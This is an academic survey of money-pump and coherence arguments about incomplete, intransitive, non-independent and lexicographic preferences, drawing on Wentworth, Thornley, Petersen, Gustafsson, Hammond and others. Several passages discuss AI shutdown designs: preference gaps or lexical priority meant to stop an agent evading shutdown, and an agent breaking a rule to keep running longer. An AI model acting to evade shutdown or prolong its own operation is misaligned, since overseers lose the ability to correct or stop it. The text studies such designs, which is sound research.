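The case for the other side begins with Wentworth (2019), *Why Subagents?*, which treats preference gaps as vetoes. In its example, one member of a pizza committee wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and any change needs both votes, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, though it may need many members. The clarinettist would be a committee of two, with one member caring about music and the other about money. He thought such committees could not be exploited, and gave financial markets as an example. Traders won't agree to redistribute their wealth among themselves, so the market as a whole has no preference between one distribution and another.

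He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) credit Nate Soares with the objection that committee members can gain by trading vetoes. In their example, John and David must share a pizza and have the following utilities.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Suppose that they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and that someone then offers them anchovy or pepperoni instead, also with equal probability. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

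| They hold | Offer | Result with vetoes | Result with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

The chance of anchovy stays at one half, and the one-in-four chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni. John's expected utility rises from 1.75 to 2, and David's from 2.25 to 2.5. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are complete.

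If three offers in four are for pepperoni, the same contract would lower David's expected utility from 2.375 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David give up his veto with a probability of only one third, which keeps the chance of anchovy at one half. This raises David's expected utility from 2.375 to 2.5 and John's from 1.875 to 2. When David keeps his veto, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked, but both now rank above mushroom. A utility function can represent this by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number.

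Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract like this exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Such preferences would then be unstable, and only those that a utility function can represent would last. They present this as a sketch and concede, for instance, that their committee is short-sighted when it trades but looks ahead when it signs contracts.

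Thornley built his reply on that concession. In the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, he proposed the Caprice Rule, which forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. An agent that follows the rule and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni won't end up with mushroom, and it needs no contract. If it doesn't know, it won't notice that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. On his reading, the argument is about a far-sighted designer who sets a short-sighted agent's preferences. The designer might be a training process, but it might also be a person who wants to keep the agent's preferences incomplete.

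He added that even this designer needs to know which offers are more likely. Suppose an agent without foresight chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. The chance of missing an improvement is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for any p. If the first case has a 60% chance, always choosing B lowers the chance of missing an improvement to 40%, but only foresight can lower it to zero.

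Wentworth answered that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will get, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. But an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose choosing B has an even chance of leading to an offer of A+, which the agent would accept with probability p. Choosing B is then a gamble that yields A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. If the agent has no preference between that gamble and A, taking A is not a dominated strategy. Petersen's theorems extend this defense to finite trees of any size.

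The defense works, but when John and David know the probabilities of the offers, the vetoes give both of them less expected utility than the contract does. Thornley's reply makes this easy to miss. A far-sighted agent that valued gambles by the same two utility functions would therefore not keep both vetoes, even without a contract. It might trade as the contract prescribes, give up only David's veto (for expected utilities of 2.25 for John and 2 for David), or give up only John's (for 1.5 for John and 2.75 for David). None of these three policies is better than another for both men.

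### Trammelling

Wentworth also suspected that the Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences, one decision at a time. Thornley agreed that it pushes in that direction, but thought the preferences would become complete only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough array of options, which might take very long or never happen. Petersen discusses this worry using the term "trammelling", which means that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent may permissibly take.

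For trees that the agent knows in advance, he and Eric Chen answer with Bradley's distinction between what preferences permit, what they require and what the agent actually does. A hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't show that it prefers hay to water, because it could equally well have walked towards the water. The proof above supports this, because every member of M is permissible at the start and the rule never adds a requirement to end up with one member rather than another. The A− that the clarinettist refuses at node 2 was unacceptable from the beginning.

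Wentworth replied that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, and its behavior is what matters to anyone affected by it. Another commenter described an agent that starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for A+. This agent won't stay with A, so it reliably crosses a gap on its way to something better. Petersen pointed out that it may still end with either B or A+. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on what the gaps are for. Reliable crossings would be a problem for a design that uses gaps to keep an agent from interfering with its own shutdown.

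Trees that grow unexpectedly are different. Suppose the clarinettist chooses between A and B, takes B, and believes that the matter is closed. Then the recruiter turns up with an offer she had never considered, to swap B for A−. She has a gap between B and A−. But she could have had A, so a rule that looks back over everything she has turned down makes her refuse. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, and proves limits on it for trees without chance events:

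- If the new branches lead only to outcomes that were already in the tree, no trammelling occurs.
- If preferences are transitive, the choice stays open among any available options that the agent cannot compare, provided it prefers no possible outcome to any of them.
- If comparability is transitive too, outcomes fall into classes, with every pair inside a class comparable and no pair across classes. The best outcomes of the different classes then never rule each other out, so the agent has at least as many options between which its choice stays open as there are classes.

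The last limit holds only when comparability is transitive. The clarinettist's is not, because she can compare both A, at (10, 2), and B, at (2, 10), with a wretched job at (1, 1), but cannot compare A with B. She therefore has no such classes. The same is true of anyone who cannot rank two good things but would take either over some disaster. The second limit still applies to these agents, but it protects an option only if the agent prefers nothing else in its whole range of outcomes to it. An agent that always prefers a little more money may have no such options.

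### One set of weights per problem

Under the contract, John and David rank the toppings by the sum of their utilities: 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy and 3 for mushroom. Similarly, in any single problem where an agent has finitely many policies and can mix them, the argument behind Wald's theorem shows that an undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of the agent's utilities, with no negative weights.

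The agent's preferences don't fix the weights, which may therefore differ between problems. Suppose that the clarinettist compares gambles by their expected scores for music and for money, and faces two problems:

- In the first she can have A, at (10, 2), or B, at (2, 10).
- In the second she can have a teaching job at (8, 3) or a bank job at (3, 5).

She has a gap in each. Suppose she takes A in the first and the bank job in the second. Let w be the weight on music and 1 − w the weight on money. Taking A maximizes the weighted sum only if 10w + 2(1 − w) ≥ 2w + 10(1 − w), so w must be at least ½. Taking the bank job requires 3w + 5(1 − w) ≥ 8w + 3(1 − w), so w can be at most 2/7. No weights fit both choices. An onlooker who inferred from the first choice that she values a point of music at least as much as a point of money would have wrongly predicted the second.

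Now suppose she knows from the start that she will face both problems, for one year each, and that the scores will be added together. The two problems then form a single problem.

| Plan | Music | Money | Weights on music that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then teaching | 18 | 5 | ½ or more |
| B, then teaching | 10 | 13 | 2/7 to ½ |
| B, then the bank | 5 | 15 | 2/7 or less |
| A, then the bank | 13 | 7 | none |

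If she tosses a coin between the first two plans, she can expect 14 for music and 9 for money, which beats A followed by the bank on both scales. An undominated strategy therefore excludes that plan, even though the same pair of choices was permissible when the problems were separate. The other three plans remain permissible, and her preferences don't favor any one of them.

Wentworth is therefore right about any stretch of the future that an agent plans as a whole. If the agent knows the probabilities, can randomize and values gambles by their expected utilities, its behavior over that stretch will fit a single utility function. Petersen is right that no single function predicts what the agent may do, because the three remaining plans need different weights. An agent that planned its whole life at the start would always act like an expected-utility maximizer with arbitrarily chosen weights.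 But if the agent keeps meeting situations it had assigned no probability to, it can keep picking new weights.

It may be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether its preferences are complete. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro (2025) reports with Daniel Cajueiro that testing whether observed choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard when the preference is allowed to be incomplete.

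### Gambles between things the agent cannot compare

The case against choosing A and then the bank assumes that the clarinettist prefers the coin toss, even though she prefers neither of its possible results, (18, 5) or (10, 13), to the (13, 7) she would be giving up. The pizza contract is similar. In all four rows, it doesn't bring John and David a topping that they prefer, as a pair, to the one they would otherwise have had.

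Philosophers disagree about whether rationality can require such preferences, and they usually discuss a case called opaque sweetening. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, still has none if either is slightly improved, and must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

According to a principle called Stochastic Dominance, the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble because it gives the same chances of better things. More formally, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome X, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as preferred as X, and for some X it is more likely to do so. Statewise Maximality conflicts with this because it permits an agent not to prefer a gamble if, however the coin lands, the agent may rationally lack a preference for that gamble's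 result. Here the agent doesn't prefer B+ to A if the coin lands heads, or A+ to B if it lands tails, so it need not prefer the sweetened gamble.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend Stochastic Dominance. They doubt that gaps are rational, so their conclusion is conditional on gaps being rational. They consider the argument that someone who knows she will have no preference once she has seen the coin may as well have none now. The same reasoning fails when one gamble pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays the reverse. She knows she will prefer one of them after the toss, but she should be indifferent before it.

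Francis and Gustafsson use an example with three equally likely states to show that counting states in which the agent has no preference as neutral leads to a cycle. A defender of Statewise Maximality might count them this way on the grounds that only final outcomes matter.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ beats G₂ in state 1, and neither gamble's outcome is preferred in the other two states. In the same way, G₂ beats G₃ and G₃ beats G₁, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes.

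They also give an example in which it seems reasonable to prefer a sure thing to a gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible results. One job comes with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts has reason to prefer the first job, even if she couldn't rank it against either of the other two. The clarinettist can likewise defend her coin toss by pointing to its higher expected scores.

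Their positive argument rests on a relation they call coin-flip indifference. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if, when a fair coin decides which of them it gets, it doesn't mind which one goes with heads. They assume transitivity and Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, on which an agent comparing two gambles can ignore the states where both give the same result. Suppose an agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z. Write gambles over three equally likely states as lists:

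1. (X, Z, Y) is as good as (Y, Z, X), since they differ only by a swap of X and Y.
2. (Y, Z, X) is as good as (Z, Y, X), by a swap of Y and Z.
3. (Z, Y, X) is as good as (Z, X, Y), by a swap of X and Y.
4. So (X, Z, Y) is as good as (Z, X, Y). Both give Y in the third state, so the agent can ignore that state, and it is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

Let X be an apple, Y poison and Z an orange. Fruit is easy to compare with poison, so an agent should be coin-flip indifferent between apple and poison, and between poison and orange. It is then also coin-flip indifferent between apple and orange, even if it cannot rank them. This makes the plain gamble as good as the same gamble with heads and tails swapped, and the sweetened gamble gives a better outcome than the swapped one whether the coin lands heads or tails.

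This argument is strong because anyone who rejects it while keeping transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle has to care whether heads brings the apple and tails the poison or the other way round. The Sure-Thing Principle is more open to challenge, because people who violate independence by paying extra for certainty, as described earlier, also violate this principle.

If the argument is right, John and David's vetoes are a mistake by their own standards, since the contract gives them the same chance of anchovy and replaces mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell can then call the contract an improvement without appealing to either man's utility numbers. But Stochastic Dominance closes few of the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose A+ is the orchestra job with one more point on each scale, at (11, 3), and the clarinettist is offered a gamble with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance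 of B. Its expected scores are 2.9 for music and 9.3 for money. Neither Stochastic Dominance nor her expected scores rank this gamble against A, at (10, 2), so she may take either.

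## Do money pumps support independence and continuity?

All of Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. His argument for independence also assumes transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes both transitivity and independence. Someone who rejects the Precaution pump can accept only part of each argument.

| Axiom | What survives without completeness |
|---|---|
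| Transitivity | A chain of weak preferences may not close with a strict one |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both sides may not reverse a strict preference |
| Continuity | If strict preferences are transitive, an objection to agents for whom every gamble on the best and worst options beats the middle one, or every such gamble loses to it |

The part of transitivity that remains is Suzumura consistency, which most of Petersen's theorems assume. Bradley's teacher, who left Ann and Carol unranked, satisfies it, and no pump in the book works against that teacher unless rationality requires ranking the two.

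The surviving arguments for transitivity and independence are harder to escape than the Precaution pump. The agent strictly prefers every trade the exploiter needs it to make, so it can escape only by choosing against a strict preference, which the clarinettist never has to do.

### Turning intransitive preferences into a cycle

The Upfront pump needs a cycle of strict preferences, and the coffee drinker who cares only about taste doesn't have one. She prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but is indifferent between one and two and between two and three. Gustafsson creates a cycle by adding small charges. If she prefers three lumps to one, she should still prefer them at an extra cent. Since she is indifferent between two lumps and three, she should prefer two lumps to three at an extra cent, even if the two lumps cost an extra half cent. Since she is indifferent between one lump and two,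 she should prefer one lump to two at an extra half cent. She then prefers one lump to two at an extra half cent, two at an extra half cent to three at an extra cent, and three at an extra cent to one.

This assumes that a tiny charge always breaks a tie, which is part of what transitivity requires. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson replies that such an indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so a version of the Precaution pump works against it. For people like this traveler, the case for transitivity is therefore only as strong as the case for completeness.

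His other route uses a wheel with three colors. Each bet gives the coffee drinker a cup with one, two or three lumps.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Three | One | Two |
| G₂ | One | Two | Three |
| G₃ | Two | Three | One |

G₁ gives her something better than G₂ on red and something equally good on blue and green. If she prefers a bet that is better on one color and no worse on the others, she prefers G₁ to G₂. For the same reason, she prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁.

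Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objected to an earlier version of this. The cycle breaks if the agent thinks that one of the colors can't come up. Preferences may also depend on the event. His example is a rock climber who doesn't know how fit he will be next year. In fair condition he will be indifferent between Mont Blanc and the slightly lower Mont Rose, and between Mont Rose and Grand Paradis, but will prefer Mont Blanc to Grand Paradis. In excellent condition he will find all three equally dull, and in mediocre condition equally horrendous. Bets on his fitness produce only one strict preference and no cycle. Mongin thinks a colored wheel wouldn't help, since each color would cover states in which the climber has different preferences.

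But an exploiter could offer bets that depend on the wheel if the climber turns out to be in fair condition and all pay the same otherwise. The cycle then returns, as long as the climber doesn't care about the colors and thinks each could come up. Mongin's objection still holds for an agent whose preferences are intransitive on average but not in any particular event.

### Allais's tickets in a decision tree

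Independence is the axiom that makes the value of a gamble a probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, compares it to Euclid's fifth postulate. An agent that drops independence can still rank all gambles consistently, but it no longer has to rank them by expected utility.

The best-known case against the independence axiom comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A machine draws one of 100 numbered balls, and four tickets pay as follows.

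| Ticket | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| S | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer P to Q, because P is certain, and S to R, because S has a much bigger prize and its 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than R's 11%. But P differs from Q exactly as R differs from S. The person who earlier took a sure $1 million over a coin toss for $3 million had a simplified version of these preferences.

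Suppose a woman with Allais's preferences owns ticket S and would rather have $1 million for certain than a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. A dealer will announce whether the ball is one of the first eleven. If it is, he will then offer her $1 million for her ticket. She can pay him $100 to cancel that offer in advance.

```
Node 1: pay $100 to cancel the later offer, or refuse
 ├─ pay    → ticket S, minus $100
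 └─ refuse → is the ball one of the first eleven?
              ├─ no (89%)  → $0
              └─ yes (11%) → Node 2: keep S, or sell it for $1 million
                              ├─ keep → $5 million (10 in 11) or $0
                              └─ sell → $1 million
```

At node 2 she would sell, so refusing at node 1 gives her ticket R, an 11% chance of $1 million. She prefers S to R by far more than $100, so she pays. If she had refused both times, she would have had S for nothing and been $100 better off whichever ball came up.

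If she instead prefers the ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million to the sure $1 million, the dealer starts her with P. If one of the first eleven balls were drawn, she would trade her $1 million for the gamble, which turns P into Q. She prefers P to Q, so she pays to cancel the offer of that trade.

Gustafsson has another pump for someone who is indifferent between the sure $1 million and the gamble, or can't rank them. A fair coin gives her R on heads and Q on tails. After heads, the dealer will let her pay $200 to swap R for S, and after tails, he will let her pay $200 to swap Q for P. She would accept either offer, but before the toss she can pay $100 to cancel both. Overall, R on heads and Q on tails gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. S on heads and P on tails gives her the same chances. She pays the $100, because otherwise she would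 have the same chances and pay $200.

This pump works against everyone with Allais's preferences, even if their preferences are incomplete or intransitive. Its only assumption about risk is that they would rather lose $100 than $200 when the chances are otherwise the same, which even people who defend Allais's preferences can accept.

The axiom also forbids preferring A to B while being indifferent between ApC and BpC, which mix the same chance of C into each. An agent that judges gambles by their worst possible prize does this whenever C is worse than A and B. To rule it out, Gustafsson assumes that making one possible prize worse makes the whole gamble worse. The agent must then prefer ApC to A−pC, and so, by transitivity, BpC to A−pC. But if the souring is small enough, the agent still prefers A− to B, so mixing in C has reversed a strict preference and the pump from the decision tree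 applies. If the agent instead does not rank ApC and BpC at all, even as equal, only completeness rules that out. Gustafsson proved in earlier work that the weaker version of independence, which only forbids reversals, does not yield expected utility even with the other three axioms.

### Green's theorem and Hammond's derivation

A woman who judged each offer separately would not pay the dealer in that tree, because she would see no point in spending $100 to keep her own ticket. The argument in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Green 1987) is about people like her. Suppose she starts with R and pays $100 to exchange it for S. If the ball is one of the first eleven, she then swaps S for $1 million. She ends up with what R would have paid, minus $100. With foresight she would see that the second trade undoes the first, and would keep R.

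Green proved that any continuous ranking of gambles that violates independence leaves such an agent open to a loss of this kind from some risky starting position, provided the exploiter can observe how the original risk turns out. If the agent starts with a fixed amount of money, the exploiter can succeed only if she sometimes prefers a gamble between two prospects to either prospect. Suppose she values a two-stage gamble at $100 but, however the first stage turns out, will then value the rest at only $90. The exploiter sells her the gamble for $100 and buys the rest back for $90 after the first stage. The mother in Machina's example has this kind of preference, since she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. Many other violations of independence don't involve such a preference, and Green concedes that his argument is grounds for dismissing those only if there is reason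 to think that the starting positions that allow exploitation actually occur.

The economist Peter Hammond derived independence without an exploiter or a fee, in Hammond (1988), *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. The later paper by Hammond, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates the assumptions roughly as follows:

- The agent has some behavior in every finite decision tree whose chance events have positive probabilities.
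- It behaves the same way at a node whether the node stands alone or belongs to a larger tree.
- The prospects it may end up with depend only on which prospects the tree makes available.

Together these assumptions imply that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Allais's preferences conflict with them in the dealer's tree without its first node, where the available prospects are S and R. The woman takes S in a single choice between the two tickets, so by the third assumption she must end up with S here too. But she would take the $1 million if node 2 stood alone, so by the second assumption she must take it here, and she ends up with R. A resolute agent gives up the second assumption, and a sophisticated agent gives up the third. The second assumption is Decision-Tree Separability applied to behavior, so Hammond's derivation depends on the same premise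 as the money pumps.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, presents the result as a theory of mistakes an agent could have foreseen. He takes an example from Leonard Savage, who reported having Allais's preferences himself but came to regard them as an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, since the total of $2,228.41 hardly looks different. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid predictable regret in every finite tree if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a version of the Sure-Thing Principle.

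Completeness follows almost automatically in this framework, because Hammond counts an agent as indifferent between two options if it would regret neither. The clarinettist's preference gaps would then count as indifference, so she would violate transitivity rather than completeness.

### What a resolute gambler gives up

A resolute owner of ticket S refuses to pay at node 1 or to sell at node 2. The dealer gets nothing from her, and she ends up with the prospect she wanted at the start. But at node 2 she has to turn down $1 million that she would by then prefer, and she then has a one in eleven chance of getting nothing. Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than an option already turned down can't help her, because it doesn't exclude the $1 million.

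She could also argue that losing after passing up a certain million is worse than losing an ordinary lottery. If she really does mind the difference, the $0 on ticket Q and the $0 on ticket S are different outcomes, and a single utility function can fit both of her choices, so she is an expected-utility maximizer. Hammond notes that economists' theories of regret take this approach by including the regret in the description of the consequence.

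### Paying not to hear the news

Allais's tickets have known odds, but Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider agents who care whether they know the odds. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and draw a ball from an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would prefer a $100 ticket on heads to one on red, and a $100 ticket on tails to one on black. No probability for red fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one half and the second requires it to be above one half.

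These people are ambiguity-averse. In general, an agent meets Elga and Gustafsson's conditions if, for some pair of prizes, it prefers a bet on one proposition to a bet on another, and also prefers a bet against the first to a bet against the second. If the evidence about the first proposition is more ambiguous, the agent is ambiguity-seeking, and the same argument applies. Gustafsson's book had treated a similar case, due to Daniel Ellsberg, by giving the unknown proportion a probability p. The new argument doesn't require such a probability, which an ambiguity-averse agent may not have.

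It does assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns something. It also assumes Learning Elimination, the principle that the agent ignores what would have happened in cases it now knows to be false. Someone who has learned that the winning number is 5 or 18 should compare two lottery tickets only by what they pay on 5 and 18. The Sure-Thing Principle instead restricts preferences before the agent learns anything. Many theories that permit ambiguity aversion violate the Sure-Thing Principle but are compatible with Learning Elimination.

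The coin and the ball "match" if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. The proof concerns what happens when the agent learns whether they match.

1. If they match, heads and red pay in the same cases, so she is indifferent between tickets on them. She is also indifferent between tails and black.
2. If they don't match, completeness leaves two possibilities. Either red is now at least as good to her as heads, or she strictly prefers heads to red.
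3. If red is at least as good, her original preference for heads over red will disappear whatever she learns.
4. If she strictly prefers heads, note that black now pays exactly when heads does, and tails exactly when red does. So she prefers black to tails, and her original preference for tails over black will disappear whatever she learns.

In the case where she loses her preference for heads over red, she owns the ticket on heads and would pay more than $2 to avoid ambiguity.

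```
Node 1: pay $1 to hear nothing, or refuse
 ├─ pay    → heads ticket, minus $1
 └─ refuse → do the coin and the ball match?
              ├─ yes → Node 2: keep heads, or take red plus $1
              └─ no  → Node 3: keep heads, or take red plus $1
```

At node 2 or 3, the red ticket will be at least as good to her as the heads ticket, so she would take the red ticket plus $1. At node 1 she therefore compares the heads ticket minus $1 with the red ticket plus $1, and she pays $1 to keep the heads ticket, which she could have kept for free. Like the Upfront pump, this tree is BI-terminating, so the argument requires only a little self-trust.

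Elga and Gustafsson add a second tree for myopic and naive agents. Such an agent starts with the red ticket, pays to exchange it for the heads ticket, and exchanges that back for the red ticket after the news. Every kind of agent described earlier, except the resolute one, is exploitable in at least one of the two trees. Earlier results covered narrower groups, such as only naive agents, or agents who satisfy most of Savage's axioms. Elga and Gustafsson say their result holds under "extremely general conditions" and covers even theories of ambiguity that nobody has invented yet. Ellsberg had denied that ambiguity aversion amounts to "throwing away utility", but they argue that it does.

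They don't count an agent as ambiguity-sensitive if it uses ambiguity only to break exact ties, since no fee is small enough to exploit it. For agents whose ambiguity aversion takes the form of preferential gaps, they defer to Gustafsson's money pumps for completeness, so the dispute about the clarinettist applies here too. They acknowledge that to infer irrationality, one would also have to answer the many objections to inferring it from exploitability, and prove that agents of some suitable kind are safe from such pumps.

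A resolute agent can do better here than just escape the pump. She can plan to accept the trade if the coin and the ball match, and to keep her heads ticket otherwise. When they match, red pays the same as heads, so she gains a dollar and loses nothing. She goes against a preference only when they don't match.

### An agent that no money pump can catch

For continuity, even Gustafsson doesn't have a full money pump, and a simple example shows why. Imagine an agent that ranks prospects by the expected number of lives they save, and uses expected money only to break ties. Write L(X) for the expected lives saved by prospect X and M(X) for its expected money. The agent's rule is:

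X ≻ Y if and only if L(X) > L(Y), or L(X) = L(Y) and M(X) > M(Y).

If both numbers are equal, it is indifferent. Rankings of this kind are called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The agent satisfies three of the axioms:

- **Completeness.** Any two prospects differ in expected lives, or differ only in expected money, or differ in neither.
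- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then L can't rise from X to Z. If L stays the same, M can't rise either.
- **Independence.** Mixing in Z gives L(XpZ) − L(YpZ) = p(L(X) − L(Y)), and the same holds for M. The differences shrink, but they keep their signs.

The agent also never follows a dominated strategy in a finite tree with known, positive probabilities. By independence, improving what it does at a later node improves the whole plan, so backward induction leads it to carry out a plan that it ranks at least as high as every other. That plan can't be dominated, because the agent would rank a plan higher if it did better in lives or money somewhere without doing worse anywhere.

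Yet no utility function fits its preferences. It prefers saving one life to receiving a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, expected utility ranks a chance p of saving the life below the dollar whenever p is smaller than u(dollar)/u(life), but the agent prefers that chance to the dollar however small p is. Even without averaging by probability, no assignment of real numbers can match its ranking. For every probability between 0 and 1, there is a pair of options, that chance of saving a life with a dollar added and the same chance without it. Each pair would need its own interval on the number line, with no overlaps, so each interval would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more probabilities than fractions.

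This agent is a counterexample to the strict coherence claim, and its preferences have no gaps. It can accept Decision-Tree Separability and every other premise of the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. Hammond's condition of avoiding predictable regret doesn't rule it out either, and Hammond assumes continuity separately.

### Expected utility without continuity

Most of the theory still holds without continuity. In *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954), Melvin Hausner showed that preferences have a lexicographic representation if they satisfy the other three axioms, with independence stated as "X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ". With finitely many outcomes, this means the agent has a list of utility functions. It compares options by their expected value on the first function and uses the next one only to break a tie.

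*Math appendix for "Why you must maximize expected utility"*, a LessWrong post, shows that the first function on such a list determines every "much better" comparison, unless the agent is indifferent between everything. X is much better than Y in this sense if the agent still prefers X after any small enough change to the probabilities in both prospects. For the agent above, the first function is lives saved. Money matters only when expected lives saved are exactly equal, and almost any change in the probabilities breaks such a tie.

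Another way to keep the formula is to enlarge the number system. Let ε be a positive infinitesimal, a number smaller than every positive real number. The agent then maximizes the expected value of lives + ε × money. Hammond uses such numbers for probabilities, so that players in a game can reason about events that would otherwise have probability zero.

### The near-pump

Gustafsson constructs money pumps against such agents using the price they will pay for small probabilities. In his Lexi-Optimist Pump, the exploiter sells the agent a chance of something it values infinitely more than money. The lives-first agent will pay $1,000 for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life, and will still pay $1,000 if the chance is a thousand times smaller. The exploiter is almost certain to keep the money and provide nothing. His Lexi-Pessimist Pump targets the person who would accept no risk of death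 for a second candy bar. That person will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small the risk.

Gustafsson says that this is only almost a money-pump argument, because the agent's payment buys a chance of saving a life, which the exploiter may have to deliver. So he needs a stronger principle than in his earlier arguments, one that forbids paying a fixed amount for a prospect arbitrarily close to the one the agent already had. He grants that this principle may be less plausible. A better decision tree would not remove the need for it, because an agent can violate continuity and still satisfy the other three axioms without being open to a sure loss. His example is an agent that follows Stochastic Leximin, a rule that ranks prospects by their chance of the worst outcome and uses the next-worst only to break ties.

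He adds that paying any sum for any increase in probability seems fanatical, but admits that an infinite difference in value might justify it. He finds the argument compelling for agents that have no rationally allowed infinite differences in their preferences. That qualification removes most of the argument's force, because an agent that satisfies the other axioms violates continuity only when it values one difference infinitely more than another. Someone who thinks this can be rational therefore has no reason to accept the stronger principle.

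Some researchers want AI systems to have preferences of this kind. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task, so that no gain on the task could make it permissible to evade shutdown. This design makes the system fanatical if it compares expected values, because any difference in the chance of disobeying, even one in a trillion, then outweighs every difference in how well it does the task. Task performance would affect its choices only when its options were exactly tied on shutdown.

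In practice, if the lives-first agent faces a finite list of choices, an expected-utility maximizer that gives lives a large enough finite weight can make all the same choices. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in expected lives between any two of the available prospects, and D the largest difference in expected money. The utility function K × lives + money gives the same choices if K is greater than D/δ, because even the smallest difference in lives then outweighs the largest difference in money. If the smallest difference is a one-in-a-million chance of saving one life and the largest sum at stake is $10 million, any K above $10 trillion per life is enough.

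So no finite record of choices could show that an agent was lexicographic rather than an expected-utility maximizer with a very large K, and the counterexample makes little difference to predicting what an AI system will do. But K has to be chosen after the list of choices is known. Once K is fixed, the lexicographic agent would pay one dollar for a less than 1/K chance of saving a life, and the maximizer would not.

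## Are there coherence theorems about behaviour alone?

If no finite record of choices can distinguish the lives-first agent from a maximizer that puts an enormous weight on lives, then someone who only wants to predict what an AI system will do may not care which of the two it is. Wentworth made the same argument about preferential gaps. A theorem that started from behavior would avoid most of the disputes so far, because it wouldn't have to assume that the agent ranks its options completely, or at all. It would need only a list of what the agent does in each situation. But with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, we can fit one to any such list.

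### A utility function for anything

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that every pattern of behavior maximizes some utility function over complete histories. A complete history includes everything that happens and everything the agent does, from start to finish. Let π be any policy that names one action for each situation the agent might meet, taking into account everything that has happened up to then. Now define:

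U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one π names at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π is certain of a utility of 1, however any chance events turn out, and no policy can do better. (Shah's own version gives one unit for each correct action. A commenter noticed that an agent might then break the rule once in order to keep running longer and collect more units. Giving a single unit for a faultless history avoids this.)

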